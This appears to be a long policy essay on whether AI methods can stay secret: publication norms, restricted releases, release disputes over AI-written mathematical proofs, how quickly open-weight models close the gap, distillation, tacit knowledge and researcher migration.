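The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019. In 2021 it published recommendations, which it had no power to enforce. It advised authors to discuss the harm their work might do, and research managers to consider such harm early in a project, when changing direction is still easy. It also advised conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers.

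A conference has more power, because it can reject a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement about the wider impact of their research. Ethics advisers looked at some of the papers, and the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds, out of thousands submitted. But rejection does not keep a paper secret if its authors have already posted it online.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers about such measures. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Support was stronger among those who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher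 priority.

In the same survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents wanted to encourage researchers to share code, data and models without requiring it. Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers.

These answers suggest that many researchers already held the middle view in 2019. But the question described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so a respondent could support it and still reject any rule that let a reviewer block a paper. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and they were more likely than the rest to work in universities, though Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of bias from this. The survey also predates the commercial boom in language models.

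### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten teams discover the same dangerous result, which it would be a mistake to publish. Each team thinks carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

When several teams have the same result, any one of them can publish it even if the others would keep it secret, so the decision falls to whichever team is most optimistic about publishing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. To bring the overall risk of a mistaken publication down to 10%, each of ten teams would have to make that mistake only about 1% of the time.

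The replication of GPT-2 looked somewhat like this. Leahy decided to withhold his model, but Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, so his decision could not keep a similar model out of circulation. The curse arises only when publication is a mistake, though, and Gokaslan and Cohen may well have been right to publish.

Teams could reduce the risk by voting. If all ten agreed to publish only with at least six votes in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to roughly 1 in 7,000. This figure is too optimistic, because teams that read the same papers and compete for the same prizes tend to make the same mistakes. Teams would also have to tell one another about a dangerous result before voting on it, and competitors have obvious reasons not to. Solaiman and colleagues asked AI laboratories to build better channels for such conversations, because OpenAI had been largely unable to learn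 how far others had got in copying GPT-2.

Voluntary restraint therefore works best when very few teams can produce the result. With two teams instead of ten, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is 19%. Restraint can also be worthwhile when it only delays publication, as long as someone tells defenders what to prepare for and they use the time. If nine teams hold back and the tenth makes the discovery six months later, defenders have six more months to prepare.

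A law could bind a team that is determined to publish, but only within the country that passes it. A voluntary norm can apply across borders, and the Munich case shows that persuasion sometimes works. Persuasion is least effective with people who think everyone else is being too cautious.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a much more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

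The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are fairly favourable here. Few developers could train such a model, so most attackers could not produce one themselves. Defenders could use it immediately, and programmers can patch the flaws it finds. The plan is weaker when it comes to installing the patches, which many organisations do slowly or not at all. Until they install a patch, its release can even make them less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

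The head start may also have been short. In the simulated cyberattack mentioned earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released a later model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Defenders had about two months with Mythos Preview before that release, which is plenty of time to patch one program but not to patch every hospital computer.

Anthropic also chose who counted as a defender. A small company whose software was not on anyone's list got no early help, although it may have benefited from repairs to the shared components it used. This kind of *structured access* gives the developer considerable power over its customers and over independent researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed limiting that power by having a neutral board decide who receives a model early. Auditors could then criticise the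 model without worrying that the developer would cut off their access.

### OpenAI's mathematical results

Who receives a result first can cause a dispute even when hardly anyone thinks the result is dangerous. During 2026 OpenAI tested unreleased models on open problems in mathematics. On 8 September it published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused the company of building on his work with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, without credit. OpenAI denies this, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

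In an open letter on 11 September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies used unsolved problems to measure their models. OpenAI then helped to set up an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, who take no pay from the company and can publish their advice. On 29 September the group wrote that it did not approve of testing closed models on difficult mathematical problems at all (quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*). According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group feared a two-tier system in which company laboratories would leave other mathematicians behind.

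OpenAI continued, but it followed some of the group's other advice. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from one unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It also released estimates of the computing power used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name.

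Some mathematicians thought this was too much to release at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within two days, experts found a significant error that led to three manuscripts being withdrawn. OpenAI had described the collection as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

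Others wanted OpenAI to publish more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked for the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. These would show other researchers where the model is weak, which they cannot learn from a selection of its successes. The failures might also help OpenAI's competitors, so a company that treats failed experiments as property has a reason to withhold them.

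On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released them in different ways. It published the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and left mathematicians to organise their own study of it. It also published a claimed disproof of a well-known assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and planned to form an outside group to explain it. The third result was a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles, rests on a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave this 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing anything.

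The advisory group had warned against this arrangement the day before, arguing that early access for a few people is unnecessary, causes delay and lends those people's reputations to the company's claims. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式*, which summarises interviews by The Verge, reports that most of the experts approved of OpenAI consulting outside researchers but wanted the material to be open for everyone to check. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought a large laboratory should not decide who may take part. He asked why OpenAI could not publish the proof and appoint experts to explain it at the same time. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, thought somebody would be unhappy whatever the company did.

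The physicists announced on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. They published about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the written text, which they admitted they did not fully understand, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, claims that within hours of the release other groups were using AI to produce similar explanations from the code. If so, the committee was withholding a text that outsiders could largely recreate.

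On 25 November the committee released everything it still had. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues defended the original delay. A computer can check that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the theorem the company announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish its claim, and the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The physicists also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They recommended a short, fixed delay for such material and compared it with the few days that arXiv's moderators may hold a preprint.

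Woit replied in his next post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that OpenAI had already advertised the result, so the month's delay only stopped experts from challenging the company's claims. A commenter added that arXiv does not publish a paper's title and abstract while hiding the paper itself. Woit's objection is strong, because the committee could not protect the public from a misleading announcement the company had already made. If OpenAI had kept quiet until the review ended, a short delay would have done much less damage.

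The committee's checks were useful but did not require secrecy. After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. The team could compare them because both were public. Hansen thought the Lean code probably still contained a valid solution.

None of this secrecy was meant to keep the proof from attackers, so Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives no reason for it. A delay to check a proof is easier to justify when it has a fixed end, but a delay to prevent misuse may have to last until a defence exists. Douglas and colleagues came to accept that the people who apply a delay should not also write the policy for it. They suggested that physicists settle the policy through a professional society, and said they would release any further material immediately,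 at least until that discussion had taken place.

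## How much of what matters is still secret, and for how long

The argument for openness assumes that secrets in AI are few and do not last long. Outsiders cannot inspect companies' secrets, but they can check what developers leave out of their papers, how soon rivals catch up, and how they seem to do it.

### What developers leave out

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included a table of the model's *data mixture*, the proportions of different kinds of text it learned from. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web and 3% from Wikipedia. Frontier developers rarely publish such a table now. They also reveal little about how they use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A competitor would like to know which tasks they choose, how they score the answers and which settings keep the training stable. Failed experiments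 are even harder to find in print. Wright (2025), in *From Patents to Privacy*, says AI companies get their edge partly from training data, model architecture, tuning methods and knowledge of what failed.

DeepSeek has published much more. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model gives the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing time, and puts the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, followed in January 2025 and explains the reinforcement learning step by step. The model writes a group of answers to a maths problem, and a simple program checks which are correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers that score above the group's average and less likely to write those that score below it. Earlier methods usually needed a second large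 model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be, but this one does not.

DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked, including one that scored each step of the model's reasoning. But it did not release the training data or the training code, and within days people at Hugging Face started a project to rebuild them.

A general idea can also leak while the details needed to use it stay secret. Two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, news broke that the model used "recurrent depth", a method that sends information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares this to a factory that passes a product several times through a few workstations instead of once through many. OpenAI disputes the report, which The Information published, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming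 unknowable* (2026). Academics had already studied related ideas for years. If the report is right, competitors knew the general idea before customers had the model, but they would still have to find out how many loops to run and how to train such a network at full size.

### How long leads have lasted

Ben Cottier traced how other groups caught up with GPT-3 in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, came out in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind had finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the paper, but did not announce it for another year. Cottier concluded that most groups were held back mainly by a lack of computing power, and then by a lack of engineering expertise. Secrecy cannot explain much of the two-year delay, because OpenAI had published the model's size, design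 and data mixture.

OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, its first model that reasons at length. When it released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but not how, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. In January 2025 Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. Rivals therefore needed only four months to match a method OpenAI had kept secret, after taking two years to copy one it had published. R1 may have been less of a match in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas more recent Chinese models can do many of the programming tasks from which Anthropic earns its money.

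The most careful general estimate of the lag is by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, who found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used an index that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), but the method can treat it as level with a slightly higher-scoring model if the difference could easily be due to chance. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

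Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in October 2025, that open models trailed closed ones by three months. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Governments worry most about the lag in cyberattack capability, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured with its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the longer attacks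 weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no defenders. In October, Epoch AI estimated a cyber lag of 6–7 months for Z.ai's next model, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four-month lag would give nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open-weight models from outside companies, which may run them badly.

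All of these estimates measure past lags. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could know when an open-weight model would reach that. AISI likewise warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A government deciding whether to protect those models needs to know how long open-weight developers will take to match them, which it can measure only after they have done so.

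### Why a short lag does not mean few secrets

Suppose two companies know the same methods, but one has a tenth of the other's computing power. If better methods make computing three times as productive each year, and each company's computing power quadruples each year, both companies can do the equivalent of 12 times as much every year. The company with less computing power will need about 11 months to get where the other is now, even though neither has any secrets from the other.

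Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. A lag of four to seven months is shorter than one might expect from that difference alone, so these companies must be making up for their shortage of computing power somehow.

Epoch AI's data on individual models show a similar pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train. Half a year of ordinary progress in methods might explain a factor of two. Moonshot may have found unusually efficient methods of its own, in which case OpenAI's secrets gave it little advantage. Or Moonshot may have trained its model on stronger models' answers or prepared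 it mainly for public tests. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong, because OpenAI has not published the figure and Epoch AI labels its own number speculative.

Data can also produce a lag, because a competitor that learned Google's entire recipe would still not have Google's data. Release dates distort the comparison too. A closed developer that spends three months testing a finished model before release appears three months less advanced than it is. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that leading companies do not always release their best models, which tends to make the measured gap too small. Anyone comparing public models in 2021 would have underestimated the gap in this way, because DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year.

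### How the knowledge spreads

The influence of published papers is the easiest to trace because researchers cite them. Moonshot, for instance, built Kimi K2 in 2025 with a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3 and acknowledged this in its report. But researchers do not cite secrets they have taken, so a count of acknowledged sources would exaggerate the importance of papers.

Distillation is easier for the model's owner to measure, because the owner can see the questions. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to distil its models. Anthropic said the same month that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.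 Google made a similar complaint about Gemini, which one actor allegedly prompted more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Critics replied that American developers had themselves trained on other people's books and websites without asking. That may be a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper, by telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages in its training data probably included some AI-written text.

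The numbers are hard to interpret because nobody outside the accused companies knows what they did with the answers. For a sense of scale, DeepSeek considerably improved six small models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges could help with a few skills, while 13 million could matter a great deal. However, a company that distils a model gets some of its abilities without learning how its developer trained it, so the developer's methods remain secret but are worth less.

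Distillation may also pass on some abilities better than others. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, although it was the best open-weight model they had tested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because American developers block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves a competitor fewer good answers to train on, but the testers did not establish that this was the reason.

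Staff who change jobs probably carry the most valuable know-how, but this channel has the least direct evidence. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* gives the example of an engineer who knows which four approaches her old employer abandoned and why. If she tells her new employer, the old one would have to describe those failures in court to sue, which could reveal them to its competitor, although judges can keep such filings confidential. Mint's *Intellectual property isn’t what it once was* describes the same difficulty in Apple's recent trade secret suit against OpenAI, which concerns knowledge in employees' heads as well as files they allegedly took. Companies' willingness to sue suggests that they think the losses are large, but nobody has measured them.

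Prosecutions such as Linwei Ding's confirm that theft happens, but they are a poor guide to how common or useful it is, because the most successful thieves are never caught.

The best evidence of independent rediscovery comes from OpenAI, the company that lost its lead. After DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek's researchers had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Within days, OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and both statements can be true. DeepSeek also knew from o1's release that the approach worked, so its researchers had less reason to fear it would waste their time. Even in this unusually well-documented case, outsiders cannot work out how much DeepSeek owed to its own experiments, to OpenAI's announcement and to OpenAI's models.

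### What an unpublished lead is worth

Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. If a developer's unpublished methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's, the rival needs *g*^(*m*/12) times as much computing power to get the same result. With *g* = 3 and a lead of four months, the factor is 3^(4/12), or 1.44, so the rival must spend $144 million to match a training run that costs the developer $100 million.

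The result depends heavily on *g*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That gives a yearly *g* of about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that *g* had risen to about 4. A value of 6 would be higher than any of these.

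| Lead in methods | *g* = 1.8 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| 7 months | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| 12 months | 1.80 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The Californian laboratory's halving method is equivalent to about 7.6 months of progress at *g* = 3 and 4.6 months at *g* = 6, so a single method like this would be an exceptionally valuable secret.

A real lead could be worth less than the table suggests. The formula assumes the rival has missed everything the leader learned in those months. If half the progress (measured in doublings) appeared in papers, a four-month lead at *g* = 3 would be worth only 1.20. A small developer might also gain little from the leader's secrets. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured improvement appears only in large models.

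Keeping a method secret for four months also gives a far smaller advantage than having ten times the computing power, but the two advantages multiply. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips and methods that are four months behind is in the same position as one with a fourteenth of the chips and current methods. This supports the argument for protecting methods as part of a policy that also restricts chips, but gives much less support to the idea that protecting methods alone would keep a well-equipped rival behind.

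The formula also covers only secrets that save computing power. A developer might know how to give a model an ability that no rival can produce, however much it spends. In that case, the lead is worth as much as the ability.

### Rediscovery by AI systems

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist from February to July 2026 according to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, argues that secrecy will soon protect much less than it used to. He made the argument in a talk published on 13 November, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. If AI systems can do research by themselves, the Japanese article explains, a company or a country could use them to arrive at a hidden technique without stealing anything. The article adds that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings unaided.

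The best-known case of this kind shows why such claims need checking. In early 2025 Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years on the answer and had not yet published it. The system proposed the same explanation within two days. But its material included a 2023 paper by the same group that already contained an important part of the answer. Completing the idea was still useful, but the system had started much closer to the unpublished answer than the first reports implied.

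AI systems can also do some of the work that produces training know-how. A benchmark called PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve an open-weight model by training it further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, and that Locus, a system from the company Intology, has since reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus trained models that collectively did better than Alibaba's official version of its small Qwen3-1.7B model. The benchmark's creators verified the results and checked for cheating. Clark is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded Anthropic and Locus used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model.

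Locus matched Alibaba's result without necessarily finding Alibaba's method, though a competitor might not care about the difference. The bigger limitation is size, because a system can try many recipes on a model this small but cannot repeat a full-sized frontier training run over and over. Hooker (2026), in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, expects automated training recipes to let more people work at the frontier, but thinks that data quality, model size and access will still matter. The halving method took $30 million of trial runs to find. An automated researcher would reduce the wage bill for finding it again and might choose better experiments, but somebody would still have to pay for the chips.

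Public hints make rediscovery much cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Nobody had published the attacks, but each fix pointed to the flaw it repaired. A paper that announces a large efficiency gain but omits the method might give an AI researcher a similar clue, although testing a training method costs far more than testing a browser attack.

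A convincing test of Achiam's claim would start with methods that a company has found and verified but never published. Testers would give an AI system the problem each method solves and a fixed budget for experiments, but no access to the company's documents, staff or models. They would record how often it found the method or an equally good one, and how often it failed. If the system found most of the methods in weeks, on a budget that many rivals could afford, keeping methods secret would achieve little. The companies with the most secrets are best placed to run the test, and they could keep the result secret too.

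Faster rediscovery would not necessarily make secrets worth less. Suppose that AI makes all research twice as fast. A rival now needs two months instead of four to find what the leader knows, but a year of research improves methods by a factor of 9 instead of 3, so the lead is still worth a factor of 9^(2/12), or about 1.44. If the leader keeps its best AI researcher for its own use, its methods will improve faster than its rivals can rediscover them, and its secrets will be worth more than before. Achiam's conclusion therefore depends on rivals having AI researchers about as good as the leader's, and enough chips to run them.

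## Whether skilled people are the scarce resource, and what follows

A rival that steals or rediscovers a method still needs people who can make it work. The talent argument is that these people are so scarce that guarding information achieves little. This depends partly on how much of their skill a newcomer could learn by reading, a question sociologists have studied in other fields since the 1970s.

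### What scientists could not learn from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work much above half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

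Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone with experience of it. Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the people with working lasers did not fully know why they worked. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group found this impossible, but an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

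Some of what the papers lacked was ordinary secrets, which scientists could have put in a letter, rather than tacit knowledge. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and another scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. The study therefore supports the talent argument less than it first appears to. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version.

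Nuclear weapons took much longer to copy. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with American weapons designers, who thought a physicist needed about five years to become useful at the job and perhaps ten to learn it properly. One had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook and failed.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Lack of skill was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war.

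MacKenzie also gives evidence against his own view. If bomb design depended heavily on local experience, new nuclear states should have failed at first, but their first tests all seem to have succeeded. The Livermore laboratory in California failed twice in 1953 despite having access to Los Alamos's documents, but it chose to try an unusual material instead of copying a working design. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, in what Nautilus calls the "Nth Country Experiment". They produced a credible design within about three years, though they never had to build it.

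Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a country without the necessary skill will progress more slowly and at greater expense but can still succeed. This seems about right. Mackenzie and Spinardi likewise accepted in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people who took short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

A recipient's ability to make a biological weapon from someone else's instructions depends heavily on what its staff know and on local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until the designers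 came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took years more.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also distinguishes one person's skill from the knowledge a team holds jointly, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. If AI teams work this way, a company gains much more by hiring a whole team than by hiring one famous researcher, who brings less than the company expects. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) she argued that covert programmes suffer especially badly because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading among their own staff. A government that barred groups within an AI laboratory from sharing their work with each other could expect the same problem.

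### How training a model compares

Training a large model takes some of the same kind of skill. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The team also had to decide what to do when training became unstable. Meta published the logbook, so anyone can read what went wrong and what the engineers tried. But someone who has only read it will be slower to recognise the next fault than someone who was there.

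The comparison with weapons is weak in other ways. Anthrax producers have to adjust their process to the local water and equipment, whereas a programmer in Hangzhou can run the same code on the same kind of chip as one in San Francisco. AI researchers can also run many small trials and measure the results automatically. Nuclear weapons designers had a limited number of tests, and each explosion destroyed the closest instruments. AI researchers therefore get much more practice, and probably do not need ten years to become good.

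AI skill is also easy to build into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Each laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Free software has done something similar for neural networks by automating calculations that researchers once had to program themselves.

This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge would delay a competent newcomer to frontier training by months or a few years, rather than the decade it takes to train a bomb designer. That is a guess, but DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, which would be hard to explain if people could learn the skill only through a long apprenticeship at an American company.

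### What very high pay shows

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few people in senior roles were receiving offers on that scale. The New York Times reported a few weeks later that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million.

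Pay like this reflects how much computing power a researcher directs as well as how scarce talent is, so it does not by itself prove Ng's 2016 claim that talent is the scarce resource. Someone who makes computing 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion a year on it, but $1 million a year to a company that spends $100 million. Salaries can therefore rise a hundredfold without skilled people becoming any rarer. Some of the money may also pay for what a recruit remembers about a former employer's experiments, although no company would say so in a contract.

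Besides skilled people, the main candidate for the scarcest resource is computing power. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models, including GPT-4, and hardware for most of the rest. These shares suggest that both inputs are important, but they do not show which is harder to get.

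DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that closed methods gave only a temporary advantage and that his company's real protection was its team and the know-how they had built up. He also said that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, not money. Chips also help companies recruit researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that the researchers he was trying to hire wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

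Which input is scarce therefore depends on the developer. Meta had the chips and was bidding for people, while DeepSeek had the people but could not buy enough chips. American policymakers who assume that every developer is in Meta's position will underestimate what a Chinese developer could do with a method that saves computing power.

### Where the researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% were working in the United States and 28% in China. Of those at American institutions, slightly more had first degrees from China (38%) than from the United States (37%). The United States had the largest share of these researchers mainly because people kept moving there.

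Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. This means that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year. Such a steep fall in one year may partly reflect delays in recording moves, so a later edition could revise it. Fortune (2026) points out that more researchers still enter the country than leave, and the United States still has more of them than any other country. People are also still emigrating from elsewhere. India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in the index in 2025, according to ThePrint.

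DeepSeek is the best-studied example of what a company can do with people who never went to the United States. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just one year in the country. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

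The company's most important staff may owe more to foreign training than that percentage suggests. The update identifies a key team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them belong to the group with purely Chinese careers. Some of the other 21 may simply have incomplete records. The 80 authors with American experience are also the most accomplished group in the study, with an average of 4,108 citations each. (Citations are an imperfect guide to skill here, because the success of DeepSeek's own papers in 2025 raised the counts.)

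The Hoover Institution concludes that the United States has a retention problem, because most of these 80 people now work in China. Its study cannot really show this. It started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it was bound to find many who had gone back and very few who had stayed in America. A 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, started instead with foreigners who had earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at American universities between 2000 and 2015. About 90% of the Chinese graduates were still in the United States in early 2017. That figure is old and covers many fields besides AI, and more recent graduates may well be leaving at a higher rate.

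The Hoover Institution argues more convincingly that China can now train frontier researchers by itself. The United States cannot keep a rival short of talent by refusing visas if the rival's own universities produce most of the researchers it needs.

### Who can use a secret

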